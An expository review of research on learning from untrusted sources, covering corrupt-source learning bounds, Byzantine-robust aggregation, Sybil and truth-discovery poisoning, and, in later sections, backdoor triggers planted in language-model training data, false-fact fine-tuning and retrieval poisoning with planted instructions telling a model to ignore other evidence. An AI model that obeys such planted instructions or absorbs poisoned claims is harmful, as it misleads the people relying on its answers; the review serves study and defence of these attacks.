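Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, showed that enough data can remove the error caused by corruption if the system knows which source sent each example and fewer than half of the sources are corrupt.

Suppose ten inspectors each test 100 random water samples from the same river, and half of the water is polluted. Honest inspectors' results will vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three dishonest inspectors could each report 60% without standing out much, which would raise the average by 3 points. If each inspector instead tests 10,000 samples, the standard deviation falls to half a point, so a report of 60% is obviously wrong. The dishonest inspectors could then exaggerate by perhaps one point without standing out, which would raise the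 average by only 0.3 points.

Hiring more inspectors doesn't have the same effect. With 100 inspectors who test 100 samples each, 30 dishonest ones can still raise the average by 3 points by reporting 60%.

The method that Konstantinov and colleagues analyse works in much the same way. It compares every pair of datasets by finding the candidate model whose error rate differs most between them. If that difference is small, the two datasets are close, and it matters little which one the system learns from. The method keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then learns as usual from the combined data of the sources it kept. Because most sources are honest, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source. Honest sources pass with high probability because they all resemble one another.

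They consider two adversaries. A *fixed-set* adversary controls certain sources from the start, like a hacker who has broken into some of the participants, and those sources can collude. A *flexible-set* adversary sees all the data first and then decides which sources to corrupt, up to a limit. This makes it stronger, because it can remove the honest sources whose data hurt it most. Against the fixed-set adversary, the main theorem in simplified form is:

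extra error ≤ 2 × *s*(*km*) + 6α × *s*(*m*)

Extra error means error above that of the best available model. There are *k* honest sources with *m* examples each, and α is the share of sources that are corrupt. The function *s*(*n*) is the largest gap to expect between a model's error on *n* honest examples and its true error. The first term is the error that limited data would cause even without an attack, using everything the honest sources have. The second is the error the attack adds, which depends on how much data a single source has.

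In many settings *s*(*n*) shrinks like 1/√*n*. With ten sources, one of them corrupt, and 10,000 examples each, the two terms are about 0.0033 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. A source that learned only from its own data would get 0.01, so an honest participant gains by sharing data even when one of the other sources is corrupt. The method can be used without knowing α, and if no source is corrupt it learns about as fast as a method with no protection. For the flexible-set adversary, the fourth root of α replaces α in the approximate rate, though Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this comes from their method of proof.

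They also proved that pooling the data before learning restores the lower limit on error. For any method that does this, there is a problem on which its error exceeds α/[8(1 − α)] with a probability above 1/20. If 30% of the sources are corrupt, that limit is about 5.4%, however much data there is. The adversary in this proof still controls only whole sources, so the difference comes entirely from discarding the record of which source sent what. This is a strong argument for keeping that record, even if the system knows nothing else about its sources.

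A third theorem confirms the conclusion from the river example. For any method, there are problems on which the error exceeds α/(8*m*) with a probability above 1/20, no matter how many sources there are. Adding sources does help if the number of corrupt ones stays fixed, because the corrupt fraction α then falls, but a contributor with a stake in the conclusion may be able to add sources too.

Separating sources also limits what a contributor can achieve by volume. As *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) explains, security then depends on the share of sources that are poisoned rather than the amount of poisoned data. For example, a company that publishes a million pages under its own name still counts as one source.

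In all of these results, a source is corrupt if its data are not a fair sample, even if every item is true, so the drug companies that published only their successful trials would count as corrupt. In the model of *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), someone looks at a dataset and then adds only clean examples to it. This can provably cause several standard methods for learning reliably from a sample, such as combining many models, to fail, because the examples are no longer independent.

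### What the best aggregators guarantee

Most recent work on this problem concerns federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model by sending updates, rather than their data, to a server. A Byzantine participant may send anything and collude with others. The server combines the updates with a robust aggregator, such as a median, instead of a plain average.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a definition of robustness that covers most of these rules:

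(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest reports from the honest average)

A smaller κ means a stronger guarantee. With *b* corrupt participants out of *n*, no rule can have a κ below *b*/(*n* − 2*b*). For 100 participants, this gives the following limits.

| Corrupt participants | Lowest possible κ | Error this allows, in standard deviations of the honest reports |
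|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 4.95 |

The error that corrupted sources can cause grows steadily with their share, even when they make up less than 50% of the total. It is also proportional to how much honest sources disagree, so ten liars can do more damage on a question that honest people find hard.

A method with a high breakdown point can still have a large error when few sources are corrupt. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the values of κ proved for common rules. At 10% corruption, the formulas give about 0.84 for a trimmed mean and 5.1 for a median taken separately on each number in the update. Some refinements also lower the breakdown point. One averages participants' updates in random pairs before applying the robust rule.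 This helps when honest data vary, but in the worst case each corrupt participant spoils a different pair, so the breakdown point falls from 50% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues also found a weakness in clipping, which pulls a distant report closer but still counts it. In one test, ten honest reports lay around zero on each of two axes, and nine false ones lay around 10. The clipped estimate drifted towards the false group even when it started from the right answer. Their own rule ignores distant reports, and its estimate settled near the honest average. However, this attack is fairly easy to resist because false reports so far away are simple to recognise.

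Modern models have more than a billion adjustable numbers. Taking the median of each number separately lets an attacker shift every one slightly, and the total error can grow with the square root of how many there are. For a billion numbers, that is a factor of about 30,000. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a method that avoids this by finding the direction in which the updates vary most and removing those that lie far out along it. This keeps the error within a constant multiple of the spread among honest updates, however large the model is, and is fast enough for ordinary training. The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 updates is corrupt. In experiments, RandEigen still worked when 20% were corrupt, stopped ten known attacks, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when nobody was attacking.

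The guarantee limits only the size of the error. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might stay within that limit at every step of training and still reach its goal overall. A contributor with a stake in the conclusion has good reason to try this, since it usually wants a modest shift in one direction.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median among up to a million participants without a central server, while keeping their data private. It repeatedly counts how many participants have a value below a certain point and narrows the range, so a participant who lies can change each count by at most one. The method tolerates just under a quarter of participants being corrupt, but it relies on an outside authority to authenticate their identities.

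### When most of those who know have the same stake

Suppose 100 sources report on ships in a region, and only five of them know whether a certain tanker loaded oil at a sanctioned port: the owner, the charterer, the buyer, the terminal and a harbour worker. The four companies will lose money if the answer is yes, so they all say no. The other 95 sources are honest but saw nothing. A guarantee that tolerates 49 corrupt sources out of 100 doesn't apply here, even though only four have a reason to lie, because its assumptions don't hold.

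Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. In that case, every honest source with enough data would have some data on loadings like this one. Here the harbour worker's data differ from everyone else's because the worker was at the loading. As *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes, an algorithm that compares sources cannot distinguish a malicious participant from an honest one with unusual data.

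*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much such differences among honest sources reduce robustness, using two numbers to describe them. *G* measures how much the sources disagree even at the best shared answer, and *B* measures how quickly their disagreement grows as the model moves away from that answer. The breakdown point is 1/(2 + *B*²) instead of 1/2, so it is a third when *B* is 1 and a sixth when *B* is 2. Below the breakdown point, a larger *G* still means a larger unavoidable error.

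The proof uses a situation much like the tanker. One small group of sources favours one answer, an equally small group favours another, and the rest have only a weak preference. The server would receive the same messages whichever small group was lying. If the others' preference is weak enough, the two groups' answers can be arbitrarily far apart, so any compromise is badly wrong in at least one case. The large honest majority doesn't help because its messages contain almost no information about the disputed point.

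The guarantees also require each identity to belong to a different participant. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether computers on a network can establish this without an authority to vouch for them. They can require each identity to do work that a single machine could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle in a limited time, but a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest one can then pass as ten. If the tests are not simultaneous, a single machine can pass them one after another and create any number of identities. Accepted identities can also vouch for new ones, but a large enough group of dishonest participants can then vouch for an unlimited number of fake identities.

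Douceur concluded that the conditions for safety, including nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous testing across the whole system, are unrealistic in large networks. If each liar can have *g* identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of false identities tolerates only a share φ/*g* of dishonest participants. For a median, φ is one half, so ten identities per liar reduce the tolerated share of liars to 5%. The formula slightly understates the tolerance, because the false identities also enlarge the total. In a group of 100, it takes ten liars with ten identities each to outvote the other 90. In the example of the seven measurements, a newcomer with seven invented sources could move the median arbitrarily far without changing any of the original reports.

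*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, and that in practice it requires costly manual or in-person checks. Even perfect certification would not help much with the tanker. The owner, charterer, buyer and terminal may be four separate, properly registered companies, but they all have the same reason to lie.

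This is also why an *honest majority* is a risky assumption. If each of 11 sources independently has a 20% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 1% chance that most of them are corrupt. That rises to 20% if the corruption comes from a single event that has a 20% chance of happening and gives all 11 the same reason to lie. The Libor banks shared such a reason during the financial crisis. In the tanker example, 96% of all sources are honest, but only 20% of those who know the answer are.

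Honest sources do not need to be a majority if the dishonest ones have different aims. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) considers a developer who buys training data from several vendors, some of whom may be teaching the model to promote products. The method requires only that more vendors teach the wanted skill than teach any single unwanted behaviour. Four honest vendors could therefore prevail against six dishonest ones who each promote a different product, but not against six who all promote the same one.

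Any method needs at least one honest observer of the fact in dispute. If the harbour worker stays silent, all the evidence about the loading comes from the four companies, and no way of combining it will produce the right answer. If the worker speaks, a rule that keeps only sources close to at least half of the others will probably discard the one true report. One honest observer is therefore not enough unless something other than agreement with other sources shows that the observer deserves more weight.

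### Replacing the majority with trusted data

A system can do without an honest majority if it has a small amount of data known to be right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows how this can work even when most of the data are false. Suppose a tenth of the data come from honest sources. Many different answers may each fit some tenth of the data, but there can be at most ten separate groups of that size. The system can therefore produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A small amount of trusted data is enough to choose among them, because choosing from a short list takes much less data than learning the answer from scratch.

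The result can be no better than the best candidate, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced rather inaccurate lists. The best way to combine the trusted and untrusted data was still an open question. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a similar result for some simple classification rules, when most crowd workers are malicious and the others make random mistakes.

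Federated systems use trusted data more directly. In FLTrust, which *FedGuard* (2025) describes, the server calculates its own update from a small trusted dataset and gives each participant's update more weight the more closely it matches the server's in direction. This works even when more than half of the participants are malicious. *Bant* (2025) instead scores participants with a trial calculation on a small clean sample, which it assumes resembles the data as a whole.

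*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which a system learned to sort images into ten classes while 60% of the participants sent updates based on false labels. With only 100 trusted images, the system reached 89.4% accuracy. A model trained on those 100 images alone never exceeded 28.7%, so most of the system's accuracy came from the updates of untrusted participants.

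The method still worked when the trusted images differed somewhat from the others. Making the trusted images grey slowed training but barely lowered the best accuracy. Leaving five of the ten classes out of them did more harm. Training became unstable, and the final accuracy was 63.6% even with 1,500 trusted images.

This is a serious problem when contributors have a stake in the answer, because the missing cases are then likely to be the disputed ones. The parties with something to hide often hold the records. A random trusted sample may miss these cases too. If they make up 1% of the total, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Someone also has to collect the trusted data and keep them free of manipulation, and whoever controls them has great influence over the result. Ruan and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis because a clean dataset is often unavailable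 in practice.

For the tanker, trusted data would have to include some loadings at sanctioned ports that were independently verified, perhaps from satellite images. With only verified voyages between ordinary ports, even a thousand of them, the system would find that the four companies usually tell the truth and would give their denial more weight.

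## Poisoning experiments on fusion algorithms and training data

The four companies in the tanker example could give a lie more weight by reporting ordinary voyages truthfully, even if the system had no trusted data. Truth discovery algorithms weight each source by how often it agrees with the others, so a source can build a good record on questions in which it has no stake, then use that weight on the one it cares about. Researchers have tested such attacks on crowdsourced data since at least 2018. Other experiments put false documents into the training data of language models, which learn from pooled text without explicitly weighting sources.

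### Two rounds of truth discovery

The general procedure, as Li and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weight behind each answer and choose the answer with the most.
3. Give each source a new weight, which is higher the more often it agrees with the chosen answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

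Suppose five sources report whether each of six tankers loaded oil at a sanctioned port. A simple rule for step 3 is:

weight = (agreements + 1) / (disagreements + 1)

Adding one to each count keeps the weight finite for a source that never disagrees.

| Source | Ship 1 | Ship 2 | Ship 3 | Ship 4 | Ship 5 | Ship 6 | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
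| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 | 7 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 | 7 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | 1 |
| D | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | 1 |
| E | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1.7 | 1 |

In the first round every source has a weight of 1, so the majority answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes and yes. A and B each agree with five of these answers and disagree with one, so their weight becomes 6/2, or 3. The others each agree with four, so their weight becomes 5/3, or about 1.7.

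In the second round, the answer for ship 6 changes to "no", because A and B have a combined weight of 6 against 5 for the three sources that say "yes". The other answers stay the same. A and B now agree with all six answers, so their weights rise to 7 each, while C, D and E agree with only three, so theirs fall to 1 each. A third round would give "no" a lead of 14 to 3 for ship 6 and change none of the answers, so the procedure stops.

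Real algorithms use other formulas for the same idea. Several researchers have attacked one called CRH ("conflict resolution on heterogeneous data"), which measures how far each source's reports are from the current estimates. To set a source's weight, it divides the total distance for all sources by that source's distance and takes the logarithm of the result. For numerical questions, the estimate is a weighted average instead of a vote.

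### Building a record and using it

If A and B are careful observers and the other three make mistakes, the algorithm correctly overrules the majority on ship 6. But suppose A and B belong to the owner of ship 6. They report accurately on the first five ships, where the owner has nothing at stake, and lie about the sixth. C, D and E are honest but careless, and all three happen to be right about ship 6. The table is the same in both cases, so the algorithm gives the same answer. In the second case, it overrules an honest majority that a plain vote would have followed.

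The lie works only because A and B also submitted accurate reports. If they had reported only on ship 6, each would have had a weight of 0.5 after the first round, and the others would have won the second round by 7 to 1.

A test of overall accuracy might not reveal the problem either. With the owner's two sources included, the algorithm is right about five of the six ships and wrong about ship 6. If the operator removed those sources, it would still be right about five, but its error would be on ship 1, where C and E are both wrong.

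The weights measure agreement, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues illustrate the value of truth discovery with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. In their illustration, it correctly places Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, although two of the sources say Kenya. But the source that says Hawaii has no better a record in the table than one of the sources that say Kenya. Each disagrees with the majority once, the first over Obama and the second over George Washington. An algorithm that starts from equal weights would need information from outside the table to side with the first source on both questions, as the illustration does.

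One partial remedy is to ignore questions on which every source agrees, because a contributor can gain weight on them just by agreeing with the others. Li and colleagues mention this step for a different reason: it made truth discovery more accurate in one earlier study. The step wouldn't help with the six tankers, since the sources disagree about every one.

### Attacks on crowdsourced answers

In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel faked a traffic jam on Waze, a navigation app that works out road conditions from its users' phones. The students used false GPS positions, according to *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (Restuccia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017). The fake jam lasted for hours, and thousands of motorists changed their routes. The students only had to make their cars seem real, but an attacker who faces truth discovery also has to make its sources seem reliable.

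*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests whether malicious workers can manipulate the Dawid–Skene model, a widely used method for combining yes-or-no answers. For each worker, the model estimates α, the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and β, the probability of answering no when no is correct. A "yes" from that worker has a likelihood ratio of α/(1 − β). The model estimates α and β from the workers' answers alone, so malicious workers can choose answers that make their own α and β high.

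The researchers added answers from simulated malicious workers to three existing sets of answers from real workers. They assumed the attacker knew the algorithm and every honest answer. A program chose the malicious answers to change as many results as possible while keeping the malicious workers' estimated reliability high. These workers mostly agreed with the honest ones where the result was hard to change, and lied where it was close.

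| Question | Honest workers | Items | Honest answers per item | Results changed with 27% malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 64 | 2,134 | 8 | Nearly 50% |
| Do these descriptions fit the same product? | 176 | 8,315 | 3 | At most 30% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 85 | 1,000 | 20 | At most 2% |

Workers who always contradicted the expected result, or who answered at random, had very little effect because the model assigned them low reliability. It assigned the disguised workers high reliability compared with honest ones. Two disguised workers, giving 250 answers each, changed more than 10% of the results on smiles, or over 213 results. The average honest worker gave slightly more than 250 answers.

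The tweet results were far more robust than the smile results. An obvious reason is that each tweet had 20 honest answers, but that can't be the only one, because the product descriptions had just three answers each and were still more robust than the smiles. People probably disagree more about whether a smile is genuine, which leaves more close results to attack. The figures also count every result that the attack changed, and some of these may have been wrong to begin with.

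Much the same team tested CRH in *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018). They built a phone app on which 30 people answered 19 trivia questions, each with four possible answers. Disguised workers could change 20% of the results, or about four questions, while making up less than 12% of all workers. If they simply backed the second most popular answer every time, they had to make up about 21%. That simpler strategy would be the best one against a plain vote. Against CRH, it wastes effort on questions the attacker can't win, such as one where the leading answer has 100 votes and the next has two, and each vote for a losing answer lowers the attacker's weight on other questions.

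### Attacks on crowdsourced numbers, and two defences

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, extended the attack to numerical estimates. In one dataset, 38 workers scored the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten workers for each text. The malicious workers had to keep their scores within the range of the honest scores for each text, so that an outlier check would not catch them. When they made up 10% of the workers, the average error on the texts they targeted was 93.69.

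The measure is the squared distance between the estimates before and after the attack, so a value of 93.69 corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points, not almost half of the scale. That is still a lot, because a 10% share allowed only one malicious worker for each text, against ten honest ones. To move a plain average that far, a single false score would have to lie about 106 points from the honest average. The malicious workers had therefore probably gained more than an equal share of the weight. In a test with 20% malicious workers, their weights were higher than those of honest workers.

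Workers who gave random scores within the allowed range increased the error only slightly. The attack weakened when the attacker could see fewer of the honest scores, although it still beat the simpler strategies in most cases. Platforms that publish each contributor's reports as they arrive, as many weather services do, therefore help an attacker.

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the reports on an item from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. This limits the effect of an extreme report, even from a worker with a high weight. The second looks for the workers whose removal would change the estimates most and discards them before combining the reports.

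Both defences reduced the error substantially, and discarding workers reduced it more. But for that defence, the researchers assumed that the operator knew an attack was under way, what the attacker wanted and how many workers were malicious. A real operator would rarely know any of this. The method could also discard an honest source with unusual knowledge, like the harbour worker in the tanker example. The median of groups doesn't require the operator to know about the attack, but it becomes less effective as the malicious share grows. On a dataset of temperature forecasts from 152 sources, with 30% malicious, the squared error was still 14.57, a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees.

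More fundamentally, both results come from false scores that a program had optimised against the undefended algorithms. An attacker who knew about the median of groups would choose different scores, and the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would do against them.

### What later attacks have changed

Privacy measures can help an attacker hide. In some crowd sensing systems, phones add random noise to their readings so that nobody can learn an individual's data. *Disguised as Privacy* (2023) presents an attack on such systems in which malicious workers hide their behaviour from truth discovery. The noise helps them in principle, because an operator who expects honest readings to be somewhat wrong has less reason to suspect a false one. *RDPP-TD* (2025) combines truth discovery with a reputation for each worker, and lists both poisoning and collusion among the threats. A reputation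 that lasts from one task to the next makes a brief attack harder, but a patient attacker can build up trust first.

The most interesting recent targets are systems that reward something other than agreement. Community Notes, which X uses to add corrections to posts and Meta has also adopted, publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The algorithm places raters and notes on a scale based on past ratings, then scores each note by the support that these positions do not explain. A thousand new accounts with identical opinions would therefore have much less influence than in a plain vote.

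But a group of accounts can also fake disagreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes an attack in which the accounts first rate other notes in ways that place them at different points on the scale. Then they all support the note they want to promote, and the algorithm counts this as agreement between opponents. This is the same strategy as the tanker owner's, except that the accounts build a record of disagreeing with one another instead of a record of being right. The analysis leaves out the components that platforms add to the core algorithm to prevent abuse, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed on X.

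*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also examines suppression. Malicious raters reduced the number of notes published in the group they targeted, partly because the filter meant to exclude unhelpful raters broke down. The paper suggests that a sudden fall in one group's publication rate could reveal an attack, but the operator would first have to know which notes belong to the group, and the algorithm's estimates of this can be inaccurate. The paper therefore recommends some outside check on which group a note belongs to.

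### A few hundred documents in a training corpus

An interested party may have no way to build up a weight in a language model, but it can publish text that the model's developer will later collect. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If an attack required 0.1% of the data, for example, the attacker would need ten times as much text for a model trained on ten times as much data, which makes large models seem safer.

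Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models also had more clean data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

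The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training corpus, more than a thousand times that share.

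The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours, such as switching from English to German after the trigger. In another test, they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results are consistent with the theoretical limits, in which the corrupted share determines the damage. The share that matters here is the share of documents containing the trigger phrase. The phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so nearly all of those documents are poisoned, and adding clean text without the phrase doesn't dilute them. Similarly, an attacker could control the result for the product with only 200 safety reports by corrupting a small part of the whole dataset.

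The experiment's implications for ordinary beliefs are much less clear. Someone who wants a model to deny a massacre or praise a drug can't rely on users to type a secret phrase. The false claim also has to compete with every document that contradicts it, whereas nothing in the clean data contradicted the gibberish. A near-constant number of documents may be enough for a claim about a subject on which hardly anyone else has written, such as a small company's safety record, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test whether the behaviours survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

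### Changing what a model asserts

Other experiments do try to change a model's beliefs, meaning only which answer it prefers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four small models on statements about 52 well-known facts. Some statements were false, for example that the capital of France is Marseille or that the atomic number of gold is 78. The researchers varied the share of false statements and wrote them in several styles, such as news reports and forum posts.

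| Share of false statements | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% when 50% to 100% of the statements are false, but the detailed results support that figure only at the top of the range. When true and false statements were equally common, the models usually did not adopt the false version, perhaps because they had learned the true one in their original training. The share of false statements clearly mattered here, as one would expect when the models also see the true version.

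With repetition, false answers replaced correct ones, while the proportion of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%. The changes often came suddenly after a long period of stability. When the training data contained only false statements, a visible shift began after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Answers about common, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's best-known facts are the safest, at least in a training run that consists of only false statements.

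Repeating a false fact in more documents may have diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model learned from documents about 40 false facts. The rate at which it believed them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, got much higher rates, partly because they used an easier test. They gave eight models 1,000 statements for each false capital city, then checked whether each model rated the false capital as more probable than the true one, which a model can do without ever volunteering the false answer. The models rated the false capital as more probable in 95.8–100% of cases.

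The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. Each model answered seven questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models led the rule to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the true capitals. The rule can correct a single wrong answer, which hides part of the effect, but the gap was already present in the individual answers.

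With false training, the game picked the false capital 10 points more often for Gemma-2-9B and the true one 26 points less often. The drop was larger than the rise because inconsistent answers often led the rule to an unrelated city. Sometimes a model still gave the right capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game had shifted towards the false one. Training on the truth afterwards restored the direct answers but did not fully restore the decisions. A general knowledge test would not have exposed the false training in Qwen3.5-9B, which scored only 0.3 points lower than a model with matching truthful training.

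Tian and Rizoiu's other test is closer to what a contributor with a stake in the conclusion might do, since few people would gain from a false claim about a capital city. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales announced legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misrepresented this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

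In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that police had arrested people for arson. After training on corrected posts it did so in three, and after neutral text in one. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that never mentioned arson. The model often repeated the story without the false number, and it learned the story even from posts with the correct figure of 24 if they used the misleading wording about arrests. An audit that checked only the number would have missed this. The experiment was small and the three training runs differed a lot (five, two and eight assertions out of 12), but it suggests that a contributor could spread a false claim by putting misleading wording around a genuine figure.

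Models that reason step by step may resist some attacks. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, trained a model on examples whose reasoning drifted from one mathematical problem to a different one. When the training data contained the most poisoned examples, this drift appeared in 64% of the model's reasoning but in only 14% of its final answers, because the model often returned to the right problem. However, the poisoned examples had correct final answers, which made the attack harder to notice but probably also helped the model recover. A contributor who also falsified the answers might corrupt more of the model's final answers.

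### Attackers with nothing to lose

Nearly all of these attackers follow a method that the researchers fixed in advance, and the attack involves no expense, effort or risk for them. In the crowdsourcing experiments, creating a malicious worker costs nothing, and no operator investigates these workers or closes their accounts. Real contributors have to pay for accounts, do the accurate work that earns them weight, and consider the consequences of getting caught. In the training experiments, the poisoned documents go straight into the training data, although a real developer might discard some as duplicates or spam. These conditions make the attacks look easier than they would be in practice.

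Other assumptions make the attacks look harder. Attackers on crowdsourced data usually try to change as many results as possible, while an interested contributor may need to change only one and could use its whole record to do so. In most of the training experiments, the attacker has a fixed set of documents and can't see which ones worked and write better ones. An attacker with months to prepare could test its false claims on freely available models first. The crowdsourcing attacks only add new workers, who have no genuine data to withhold. A company that already supplies much of the evidence could both submit false reports and withhold genuine ones.

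The experiments show that these attacks can work, but not how often anyone will try them. Restuccia and colleagues note that malicious participants in crowd sensing often just want to earn a reward with little effort. Such people are unlikely to answer hundreds of questions correctly to gain influence over a few. A tanker owner might make the equivalent effort, since reporting ordinary voyages accurately takes it almost no work. The risk of exposure is more likely to deter an established company, which could lose its customers if someone proved that it had lied, than the owner of a few anonymous accounts, who can abandon them and start again.

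## Experiments with language models that read contaminated evidence

Someone who plants a false document in a training corpus has little control over which answers it will affect. An attacker can more easily target a particular question by planting the document in a database that the model searches for evidence. The document then only has to be among the few that the model retrieves for that question and lead it to the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this attack. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, writes a few texts that support the answer, and adds them to the database. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, the attack could succeed 90% of the time.

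The millions of other texts offer little protection because the model never reads most of them. If it reads only the five highest-ranked texts, five planted ones can take every place. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. The 90% success rate therefore describes cases in which honest evidence is in the minority, and doesn't show what a single false document can do among several honest ones.

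### Replacing one, two or three documents out of three

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, varied the number of false documents directly. They collected 638 claims about politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life, and human annotators gave each claim one of six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. A language model then read three documents about each claim and chose a label. The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three of the documents, using four kinds of contamination:

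- misleading passages written to persuade language models rather than people
- documents in the style of PoisonedRAG that argue for a wrong label, usually the opposite one
- genuine news reports or official documents with key names, numbers, dates or causes changed
- passages posing as official documents that instruct the model to ignore the other evidence and return a particular label

The experiments used GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with four methods. The direct method produces a label in one step. RAFTS writes an argument for each side and then judges between them. SAFE splits the claim into separate facts and checks each one. STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages before deciding. The table gives the share of exactly correct labels, averaged over the eight combinations of model and method.

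| Contamination | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered genuine documents | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| PoisonedRAG-style documents | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Misleading passages | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Instructions | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

Altering one of the three documents cut accuracy by almost half. When all three were altered, accuracy was well below the 17% expected from picking labels at random, which suggests that the models often followed the false text.

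Each false document also replaced a genuine one, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from lost evidence. The results for STEEL suggest that this part is small. With GPT-5.4, STEEL scored 53.9% on clean evidence and 53.3% when instructions replaced two of the three documents. It apparently disregarded the instructions, and it was almost as accurate with one genuine document as with three. When a single altered document replaced a genuine one, its accuracy fell to 32.9%, so the false text probably caused nearly all of that fall. Many of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since some of the claims came from fact-checking websites. Losing genuine documents would probably matter more for a claim about an obscure company.

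### Why altered documents did the most damage

An altered document keeps the style, the apparent source and most of the facts of the original. Wang and colleagues attribute its effect to this combination, which leaves no signs of poor quality for a model to find. Comparing documents may not help much either, since an altered report differs from the others only on the point that matters. An instruction to ignore all other evidence is much easier to recognise, because genuine reports rarely contain one.

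This ranking is only an average. The table below gives the accuracy of GPT-5.4 with each method.

| Method | Clean evidence | One altered document | Three altered documents | One instruction | Three instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 42.8% |

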